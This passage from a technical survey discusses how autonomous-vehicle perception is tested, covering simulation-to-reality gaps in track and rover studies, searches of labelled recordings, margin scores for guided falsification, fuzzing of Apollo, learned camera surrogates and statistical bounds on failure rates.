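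The evidence for guided search is weaker for camera images. The drone search by Habeeb and colleagues found collisions in seven scenes where random flights found none, but those scenes consisted of simple shapes under constant light. Random sampling was enough to find failures in ISU-Test, where Gemini failed on about eight of 540 random scenes even under the relaxed rule. If a model failed on only one scene in 100,000, a sample of 600 random scenes would have a 0.6% chance of including a failure. The guided search would do little better at the start, because every scene without a failure would score exactly 1 and the genetic algorithm could only search for variety. A margin based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers could distinguish those scenes, if those probabilities are available.

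## Self-driving on a test track: whether simulated violations recur

Almost every failure described so far happened in a simulator, a game or a generated picture. Some would also happen on a road, while others occur only because the simulation is wrong. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a simulated failure that doesn't recur in reality a false alarm. The opposite error is a missed failure, where the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, and missed failures give them false confidence. Testers can count false alarms by repeating the simulated failures in reality, but to find missed failures they must also repeat tests that the vehicle passed in simulation.

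Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did both with a full-size car.

### The car and the hesitating pedestrian

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source self-driving software from Baidu, at the GoMentum Station test site in California. It turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program fixed the starting positions and the pedestrian's speed (1 m/s), and drew three numbers uniformly at random:

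- the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 m)
- the length of the stop (1 to 3 seconds)

The car had a lidar, three cameras and satellite positioning. But Fremont and colleagues describe Apollo's obstacle detection as neural networks that process lidar data, and they mention no role for the cameras in it. Their study is therefore evidence about whether a whole self-driving car's simulated failures recur on a track, and only indirect evidence about camera perception.

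For the simulated tests, they built a digital copy of the site from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs, and connected Apollo to it through the LGSVL simulator. The safety property was

□ (dist > 2.5)

where dist is the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The margin of a run is the smallest distance minus 2.5. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre and the side only 0.95 m, so a pedestrian at the 2.5 m limit is 40 cm from the bumper if straight ahead, but 1.55 m from the door if beside the car. Some violations were therefore not close to a collision.

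### From 1,294 simulations to 23 track runs

VerifAI drew 1,294 cases from the program's distribution, and 2% of them (about 26) violated the property. Afterwards, the group plotted the margin against the parameters to choose cases for the track. They picked two cases that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two with only passes around them. They left out another cluster of failures, at long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

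| Case | Simulated margin | Track runs | Violations on the track | Track margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 to 3.69 |
| Unsafe 2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 to 0.74 |
| Borderline 1 | 1.55 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 to 5.39 |
| Borderline 2 | 2.28 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 to 11.88 |
| Borderline 3 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 to 3.86 |
| Safe 1 | 2.95 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 to 6.00 |
| Safe 2 | 3.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 to 6.50 |

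The unsafe cases violated the property in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the other cases met it in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. In one run of Unsafe 1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, then hit the dummy. Both unsafe cases violated the property at least once, so neither was purely a false alarm. However, a tester who ran Unsafe 1 only once would have had about an even chance of dismissing it.

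The missed failure came from Borderline 3, where the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m in one track run. Its simulated margin was larger than that of Safe 1. At least in this case, the failures near it in the plot were a better warning than the margin.

Even with the 93.3% figure, simulation could have missed many failures, because passes were so much more common than failures. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 simulated failures are real, there are about 16 real ones. Simulation would have missed just as many if only 1.3% of its passes failed on the track, and 15 runs are far too few to rule that out. More runs would have been laborious, since setup took about eight people half a day and about 25 runs took another half day.

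### Timing, motion and perception

Some of the mismatch came from timing errors. The platform that pulled the dummy could not be set to start after a delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand when the countdown ended. If the dummy moves at 1 m/s, a one-second error puts it a metre from where it should be.

To remove this error, the group worked out the actual delays and distances from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The paths still differed. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's exact position, so the group had to move the simulated car slightly.

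The Skorokhod metric scores the difference between two runs by their worst deviation in position or time. A car that is 1 m off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. By this metric, track runs differed from their simulations by 5.1 to 10.9 on average, and repeats of the same simulation differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation between repeats must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A simulated margin of −0.27 could therefore easily change sign in a second simulation.

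The study can't show how much of the remaining difference came from perception, because it compared the vehicles' paths and not what the networks detected. Fremont and colleagues list sparser lidar points and artificial images as possible causes. They also replayed the track recordings to find a likely cause for each of the six violations. In four, Apollo's planner switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Perception failed only in the sixth, a collision, when Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

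If those causes are right, a search for perception-contract violations could have found at most one of the six failures, and none of the six is a confirmed camera failure. Success with planning failures is also weak evidence about cameras. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports practitioners' view that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

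### Searching recordings for the same scene

A tester can look for a scene in recordings of real traffic instead of rebuilding it on a track. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, describe the simulated failure as a Scenic program and search for recordings that the program could have produced. The tester can then run the perception module on the matching recordings. The search uses labels for each object's position, heading, lane and behaviour, and does not examine the pixels.

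In their example program, `ego` follows its lane and changes lane once its distance to a stationary car falls below a threshold between 1 and 15 m. Suppose a recording contains one parked and one moving car:

1. The algorithm assigns the program's cars to the recorded ones. If it tries the parked car as `ego`, the match fails, because the program never lets `ego` stand still, so it swaps them.
2. It checks whether the program could have generated the opening scene, with the other car visible in `ego`'s lane.
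3. It converts each car's behaviour into a state machine and steps through the recording. At 20 m, `ego` can only follow its lane. At 14 m, it can follow the lane or change it, because the threshold could lie on either side of 14. The algorithm discards every possibility that contradicts the label.
4. If each car has at least one possibility left at every step, for as long as the tester requires, the recording matches. Otherwise, the algorithm tries another stretch of the recording or another assignment.

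No recording will contain a car exactly 8.31 m ahead at exactly the angle the fuzzer found, so the tester first has to find ranges over which the failure persists, like those in the failure rules for the Grand Theft Auto scenes.

Kim and colleagues tested the search on four scenarios, each with five 20-second videos from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The search judged 16 of the 20 videos correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two vision-language models from 2024. The comparison favours the search because it received the labels, while the models had only the images and also had to point out the right objects. All four of the search's errors came from wrong labels. In one video, a car was turning left, but the labels recorded it as switching from a left turn to a right turn. The running time grows about linearly with the length of the recording but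 exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects, there are up to 40,320 assignments to try, and the search reached its 10-second limit.

An earlier version, which searches single images, is closer to what a perception contract needs. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) searched 700 nuScenes images for five kinds of scene in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. The algorithm found all 49 matches that three people had agreed on, plus 20 more. The people had missed 12 of those 20, and the other eight came from wrong labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the junction when they were on the pavement. Neither the people nor the algorithm found an image of a car cutting in from the right. Empty results like this are likely for the rare scenes that fuzzers look for, but a developer can use them to decide what to record next.

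Neither study ran a perception module on the images it found, so the results show that the search works but not whether simulated failures recur. The search also ignores any feature missing from the labels, and the 2021 experiment used only position, heading and object type. For the failure with orange cones in front of an orange car, a search using those labels would return cones in front of cars of every colour. The detector would probably handle most of these images correctly, so the tester might dismiss a real failure as a false alarm.

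### Camera failures in simulation and reality

To determine whether the images caused a mismatch, researchers need to measure more than the final outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, and only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the effects of images and motion by replacing the simulated parts of a test with real ones. A network that turns camera images directly into driving commands steered a small car, which had to follow a lane and avoid two obstacles. The group trained the network on real images from one room, then tested it in that room and in another with a different floor and background.

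| Set-up | Failures in the training room | Failures in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| Everything simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated images | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Real car, real images with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Everything real | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

(The results for the training room come from the harder of its two obstacle courses.)

In the training room, the simulated failures were false alarms. They persisted when a real car drove on simulated images and disappeared when it drove on mostly real ones, so the images caused them. In the new room, simulation missed every failure, probably because it didn't reproduce the unfamiliar surroundings. It is less clear there whether the simulated images or the simulated motion was at fault, because the group did not test a real car with simulated images in that room.

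The simulator also reproduced the car's motion poorly, with a left-turn radius of about 1 m instead of the real car's 1.8 m, but perception mattered more. A second driving system, which used lidar, failed in four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. When the group gave that system's planner the true obstacle positions, every run succeeded in both settings. These samples are small, and five runs on one course give much less evidence than runs on five different courses.

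In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a wider variety of cases. Their rover follows a taped track by camera, and each test adds at most ten small circles of noise to the camera image. They searched for patterns of circles that change the steering a lot while altering few pixels. They then took 30 patterns that had made the rover leave the simulated track and 30 that hadn't, and tried each once on the real rover. They compared each real run with two simulated ones, for a total of 120 comparisons.

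| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 95% recurred, but the real rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so a pattern picked at random would have caused a real failure 72% of the time. Of the 59 simulated passes, 28 (47%) failed in reality, so a pass in simulation was hardly any evidence of safety. The tracks may partly explain this, since the simulated one was a large oval and the real one had tighter turns. Circles of noise also change pixels rather than the scene, and fog or low sun could give quite different rates.

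In the study by Fremont and colleagues, simulated failures did not match the track result in 3 of 8 runs, a higher rate than for simulated passes (1 of 15). For the rover, simulated passes were wrong more often than simulated failures. A tester can't assume that either study's rates apply to another vehicle or simulator.

Even when a module gives the same output on a real image and its synthetic copy, it may depend on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with copies from ten image generators. For each image, they looked for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped where that change fell. For all three networks they tested, similar outputs were at best weakly related to similar maps. A network might steer correctly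 on both images but rely on the lane markings in the real one and on an artefact in the sky in the copy. A fuzzer that altered the copy's sky would then find failures that don't recur on the real image. Agreement on ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence that violations found on synthetic images will recur on real ones.

An easier check compares simulators and needs no real images. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes false alarms specific to one simulator but keeps those caused by a flaw all three share. It can also discard a real failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces, and it can't reveal failures that all three miss.

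## What the cases share, and why violating images remain hard to find

The table compares the main cases. A component violation is an error by the perception module, and a system violation is a failure of the whole vehicle.

| Case | Contract or property | Images | Guidance | Violations found | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, Astorga and colleagues | Contract derived from the controller | Gazebo simulator | None | Component | None |
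| Car detection, Kim and colleagues | F1 score above 0.8 | Grand Theft Auto V | Rules learned from earlier failures | Component | None |
| Taxiing, Fremont and colleagues | Within 1.5 m of the centreline | X-Plane simulator | Random runs, then cross-entropy sampling | System | None |
| Drone course, Habeeb and colleagues | No collision | Simple renderer | Direction of nearby obstacles | System | None |
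| Landing, Li and colleagues | Contract fitted to the module's usual errors | Gazebo simulator | Exclusion of conditions with large errors | Both | Google Earth images in a follow-up |
| Edited photographs, Woodlief and colleagues | Share of correct pixels falls by less than one point | Photographs with pasted objects | None | Component | People judged the realism |
| Generated images, Mozumder and colleagues | Traffic rules | Diffusion model | None at first, later a choice of features | Wrong driving commands | People inspected samples |
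| Car cabin, Sorokin and colleagues | Twelve weighted answers | Rendered cabin | Genetic algorithm | Component | 53 scenes rebuilt in a real car |
| Track test, Fremont and colleagues | More than 2.5 m from the pedestrian | LGSVL simulator | None | System | 23 track runs |

No case in the table combines a contract tied to the controller with a guided search for images that violate it. Only the lane-keeping and landing studies connect the allowed error to what the controller does with it, and neither used its contract to search for violating images. The taxiing, drone and cabin searches chose tests by a score, but the score came from the vehicle's motion or from a list of weighted answers.

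Choosing a source of images involves a trade-off between exact ground truth and realism. Sorokin and colleagues tried to get both by passing their cabin renderings through image generators, but the generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera's viewpoint, so the picture no longer matched the scene description. A method that changes only the style of a rendering raised agreement with the real car by 2.6%, but the images still differed clearly from photographs on two standard measures.

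Few studies checked their results against reality. The 2025 landing study by Li and colleagues used Google Earth images, but with artificial snow and lighting. Only the cabin and track studies rebuilt scenes physically, and only the cabin study compared a camera module's outputs on the original and rebuilt scenes.

### Scores that give no direction

Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, attribute the difficulty of finding violations to the vast number of possible tests and limited knowledge of where to look. A score is meant to supply that knowledge, but it often gives little guidance on where to search next.

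A yes-or-no contract is the extreme case because every passing image gets the same score. If 500 images all pass, the search has no basis for choosing which to alter. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) therefore calls true-or-false verdicts unsuited to hill climbing, in which an optimiser keeps moving to a better neighbouring test. The remedy is a graded margin, like the one worked out for lane keeping.

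A margin built from minima and maxima doesn't reflect most of what happens in a test. If a contract limits both a distance error and a heading error, the overall margin is the smaller of the two margins. A change that makes the heading estimate much worse has no effect on the overall margin as long as the distance margin remains smaller. Similarly, the margin of a 30-second run depends only on its worst moment, so bringing the vehicle closer to danger at every other moment leaves the margin unchanged.

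*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) examines an alternative called additive robustness. For two positive margins x and y, it replaces the minimum with

1 / (1/x + 1/y),

which changes whenever either margin changes. Here are four invented tests, with both margins already on a common scale:

| Test | Distance margin | Heading margin | Minimum | Additive |
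|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The minimum gives A and B the same score, although B is closer to a heading violation. The additive score distinguishes them, but it also ranks D as more promising than C, even though C is closer to a violation. The 2019 paper likewise concludes that additive scores aren't always better.

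Contracts of the form "if this happens, then that must hold" have the opposite problem, because their margin is a maximum. Suppose a module must not overestimate a pedestrian's distance by more than 2 m when the pedestrian is within 20 m. The margin is

max(true distance − 20, 2 − overestimate).

With the pedestrian at 35 m and an overestimate of 1.9 m, the margin is 15. If the fuzzer adds rain and the overestimate grows to 3 m, the margin is still 15, so the fuzzer discards the rain, even though rain would have been the right change for a pedestrian at 15 m. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) reports that most industrial specifications have this form, with a trigger and a required response. It treats the parts of a formula as separate options and uses a bandit algorithm, like the one in VerifAI, to select which part to work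 on next.

### Jumps, missing gradients and rejected scenes

Even a well-designed margin depends on the module's output, which can change abruptly. A detector usually discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a slightly darker coat lowers the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49, the output changes from a distance of 20.5 m to no report. The margin just before the jump may have been a comfortable 1.5 m. A tester with access to the confidence can use it as an additional score, since it falls gradually before the box disappears. Averaging the score over many frames also smooths the jumps but requires more images per test.

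The output can also change when the scene stays the same. Sorokin and colleagues gave a cabin system the same input repeatedly and got consistent answers just over 90% of the time. A small improvement in the score can therefore be noise. The team considered the variation small enough to ignore during the search, but for the comparison with the real car they ran each image three times and took the majority answer.

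Gradients would help a search choose a direction. Software can calculate how each pixel affects a neural network's estimate, but most renderers don't report how the pixels would change if the sun were slightly lower. A tester can measure this by changing one parameter at a time, but that is slow. For the six parameters of the taxiing study, finding the direction of a single step would take seven 30-second runs, or three and a half minutes. The result would also be unreliable near a jump. This is why most searches over scenes use genetic algorithms or adaptive sampling, which need only the scores.

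When Scenic rejects a scene, for example because two cars overlap, the scene gets a fixed value instead of a margin. That value doesn't show whether a slightly different scene would have come close to violating the contract. A search algorithm that fits a curve to all the scores could also treat the fixed value as a measured margin and avoid similar scenes. Some of these are valid and hard for a detector, such as scenes where one car almost touches and partly hides another.

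Sorokin and colleagues repair such scenes instead of rejecting them. When the genetic algorithm combines two cabins and puts a suitcase and a child in the same place, the program replaces the conflicting features with predefined values that fit together, so every proposal produces an image and a score. But a repaired scene differs somewhat from the one the search proposed, and the predefined values may come up more often than others.

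### Finding the same failure again

Once a search has found a failure, its score usually rewards staying nearby, as happened with cross-entropy sampling on the runway. Combining the margins of several rules by taking their minimum makes this worse. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a simulated car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 m of the road's centre line. If one of these rules is easy to break, the search keeps finding violations of it and hardly tests the other.

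The tool Synthify picks one rule at a time and searches for a violation of that rule alone. It usually picks the rule that looks most promising so far, but with a fixed probability it picks one at random. On eight control systems, Synthify's violations covered 137.7% more of the individual rules than those of PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, and its success rate was 83.5% higher.

Synthify also replaces the neural controller with a simpler program that imitates it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing rules separately. None of the eight systems used a camera. The method should also work for a perception contract with several clauses, but it can't distinguish failures that break the same clause for different reasons. For example, glare and fog can both make a perception system overestimate distance, and a search that has found violations caused by glare may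 never test fog.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

A tester who finds an error in a module still doesn't know whether the error matters. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) searched for perception errors and then followed some of them through to the car's behaviour. Their fuzzer, SimsV, tests version 7.0 of Apollo, a later release of the driving software used in the track test. This version combines a lidar with two cameras, so the results are not about cameras alone.

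SimsV starts from ten scenes in the LGSVL simulator, each with one obstacle. It adds, removes, swaps, moves or rotates obstacles, or changes their speed. Apollo then drives for five seconds, which gives about 50 frames. For each frame, SimsV pairs the obstacles Apollo reported with the actual ones to minimize the total distance within pairs. It pairs cars only with cars and pedestrians only with pedestrians. An actual obstacle left unpaired counts as missed.

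Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds, 300 for each of four set-ups. Neuron coverage guided three of the set-ups, which used the camera alone, the lidar alone or both. The fourth used both sensors and kept scenes that raised the average number of missed obstacles. The camera alone performed worst. Even with both sensors, Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles on average in half of the coverage-guided rounds. (The paper gives this figure as six in ten, but its median recall of 0.6 means that four in ten were missed.) In the median round, Apollo detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%.

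Guidance by neuron coverage put most obstacles to the left of the car, while guidance by the score based on missed obstacles spread them around it. Pham and colleagues conclude that raising coverage doesn't raise the number of missed obstacles. Coverage also had little room to grow, rising only from 81% to 83% in the lidar network over 300 scenes. The experiments include no unguided runs, so they can't show whether either score works better than random changes.

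The group then selected rounds with many errors close to the car or its path and let them continue for up to 45 seconds. Eleven of these rounds ended badly. The paper describes eight collisions, four failures to reach the right lane or destination, and one unnecessary stop. These total 13, so some rounds may be counted twice.

In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected. When the group replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the collision no longer occurred, which is good evidence that the missed detection caused the crash.

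In other cases, the outcome depended on when Apollo missed the obstacle. If Apollo detects a pedestrian more than 15 m away, it accounts for the pedestrian when planning its path. At closer range, it is supposed to stop if the pedestrian is on that path. In one crash, it missed the pedestrian at both distances. In other runs, it missed the pedestrian at first but detected them at close range and slowed down. It then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting and ended up in the wrong lane.

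This helps explain why so many misperceptions do no harm. An error matters only if the obstacle is near the car's path and the error lasts through the moments when the planner needs the information. In a slow car there may be several such moments, and one correct detection can be enough to prevent harm. The 11 bad outcomes in 1,200 rounds don't give a rate of harm, because the group continued only selected rounds past the first five seconds and didn't publish how many. Some of the others might have ended in a crash if they had continued.

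### Errors spread over many frames

One of Apollo's collisions is especially difficult for contracts on single images. Apollo had detected a pedestrian when it planned its path, then failed to detect them for a few frames and planned a new path that didn't account for them. Over the four-second episode, it detected the pedestrian in about 45% of frames. Detection became reliable only half a second before the impact, which was too late to stop.

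In principle, a contract derived from an invariant covers errors that build up, because it keeps the vehicle inside the invariant at every step. The guarantee fails when a module meets the contract on most images but not all, as the landing system does, and then it matters how the violations are spread out. At ten frames per second, Apollo missed the pedestrian in about 22 of 40 frames. If the misses had fallen on every second frame, the planner might have handled the gaps, but 22 misses in a row would have left it without the pedestrian for more than two seconds. Scoring images one at a time doesn't distinguish these two patterns.

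SimsV addresses this by measuring the share of frames in which Apollo detects each obstacle. This reveals unsteady detection but ignores the order of the frames. A contract could instead forbid more than, say, three misses in a row for any pedestrian within 15 m. Temporal logic can express this rule easily, but each test would need a sequence of images, and the tester would have to decide how the car moves while the camera records them. Modules that combine several frames need such sequences anyway.

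### Replacing the camera with a learned model

Rendering sequences makes tests more expensive, and a learned surrogate can bring the cost down. The surrogate is a neural network that takes the vehicle's state and draws the image the camera would record there. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the resulting loop as

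ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, C(P̂(ŝₜ))),

where ŝₜ is the simulated state at step t, P̂ is the surrogate camera, C is the network that turns an image into a command, and f is the vehicle's physics. Only the camera changes. The group could simulate 1,000 runs of 20 steps in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Because the surrogate is a neural network, it can also supply the gradient that renderers lack.

The surrogate's images always contain some errors, and the size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect on the vehicle. Geng and colleagues therefore train the surrogate with two goals. The first is to reproduce the real image, with extra weight on pixels that influence the controller, which they find by covering one small patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the command changes. The second is for the controller to give the same command for the surrogate's image as for the real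 one.

MountainCar, a simple game in which a weak car must gather momentum to climb a hill, shows why the second goal matters. The GAN in the table is an older kind of image generator that testers had used as a surrogate.

| Surrogate | Image error | Error in the command | Deviation of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| Trained on images only | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
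| Trained on images and commands | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |

(The last column gives the average difference from runs with the original camera, as a share of each state variable's range.)

The surrogate trained only on images generated them about 20 times more accurately than the GAN, but the car's path was hardly any closer to the real one. Training on commands as well brought the path much closer, though the images were slightly less accurate. On a braking task in the CARLA driving simulator, the gain was much smaller, with a deviation of 4.45% instead of 5.28%.

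A surrogate trained on a controller's commands fits only that controller, so a tester may have to retrain it whenever the tested network changes. It also learns to reproduce the controller's behaviour on sampled images, which may not include the rare images on which the network fails.

Geng and colleagues' surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. This makes proofs easier, but unless the weather is part of the state, no search over the surrogate can find a failure caused by fog. Akinwande and colleagues add physical conditions as inputs. For a colour version of a similar braking task, their surrogate takes the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. They trained it in about 30 seconds on frames from 150 simulated drives in CARLA. It doesn't model rain or dirt on the lens, so a search over it can't find failures caused by either. Their analysis also lets the sun's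 height change freely from one step to the next, 20 times a second, so some of the failures it finds might require the sun to move faster than it ever does.

### Why uniform sampling was enough

In the braking task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a network estimates the distance from the image. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and simulated 5,000 random starts in each. Each run covers up to 11.9 seconds of driving, so all 50 million would take almost 19 years in a real-time simulator. Uniform sampling found most of the failing runs. In total, the search found failures in 3,464 cells with an older greyscale surrogate and 3,498 with the new colour one.

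Akinwande and colleagues don't explain why such a simple method did so well, but their braking constants suggest a reason. At full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In roughly 32% of the starting range, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, so the car crashes whatever its camera shows. About 3,300 cells contain at least one such start. These make up nearly all the failing cells, leaving only 150 to 200 in which the network or the controller must have caused the failure.

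So most of these failures form one large region in a space with only two dimensions, and they have little to do with perception. Uniform sampling was almost certain to find them, so its success here is weak evidence that it would find an error that occurs only with a particular sun angle, an unusual vehicle and a wet road together. A tester who wants to compare search methods on a task like this should first remove the starting conditions from which no controller could stop.

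### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation leaves it unclear whether the module is safe or the search looked in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing score-guided fuzzers give no formal guarantee of coverage. They propose learning a simplified model of the system and generating tests that work through its states, which would make coverage measurable. The guarantee would still apply to the learned model rather than the system itself, and their published results cover only early steps, such as turning a Texas traffic handbook into test scenes.

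If a random test fails with probability p, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of at least one failure. So if n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, that bound is 0.1%.

The bound has conditions:

- The tester must draw each scene independently from one fixed distribution, and decide the number of tests in advance.
- The module must stay the same throughout, and the ground truth must be correct.
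- If the bound is to say anything about traffic, the distribution must match how often each scene occurs in traffic.

A guided search deliberately breaks the first condition, because each result influences the next choice. Three thousand guided tests without a violation therefore don't give a bound of 0.1%. They may be better evidence than random tests if the score led the search towards failures, or worse if it led the search to scenes where failures are rare, and the tester can't tell which. If a guided search does find failures, the tester can correct for the guidance by weighting them. For example, a failure in a scene that the search drew 50 times as often as it occurs in traffic counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This correction doesn't help when the search finds no failures, because there is nothing to weight. The practical solution is to set aside part of the budget for random tests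 and calculate the bound from those alone.

The braking task shows how far such a bound is from a proof. After 5,000 uniform samples without a failure, the failing share of a cell is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. With the greyscale surrogate, sampling found no failures in 6,536 cells, and a bound that holds for all of them at once rises to about 0.24%. Akinwande and colleagues therefore marked these cells "unresolved" and tried to prove each one safe. They succeeded for all 6,536, so the search had missed no failures in them, but the whole procedure took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With the colour surrogate, 1,825 cells were still unresolved after 550 hours, nearly all because the analysis hadn't reached them.

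The proofs were also easier for a less accurate network. With ten hours of computing time per network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe for a simple network with an average distance error of 0.38 m, but only 10 for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 m.

All these results apply to the surrogate's images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound on the difference to future work. One could get such a bound by running the vehicle with the real camera and with the surrogate from the same random starting points, and recording the largest difference between the two paths. With n pairs of runs, the chance that a new pair differs by more than that is at most 1/(n + 1). If the vehicle's path with the surrogate stays clear of danger by more than the recorded difference,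 the vehicle is also safe with the real camera, except for that remaining chance.

Geng and colleagues compared 20 pairs of runs for each system. That number of pairs would leave a chance of up to 1 in 21, or almost 5%, and millions of further runs on the surrogate would not reduce it. To reduce it to 0.1%, a tester would need 999 pairs, each including a run with the real camera.
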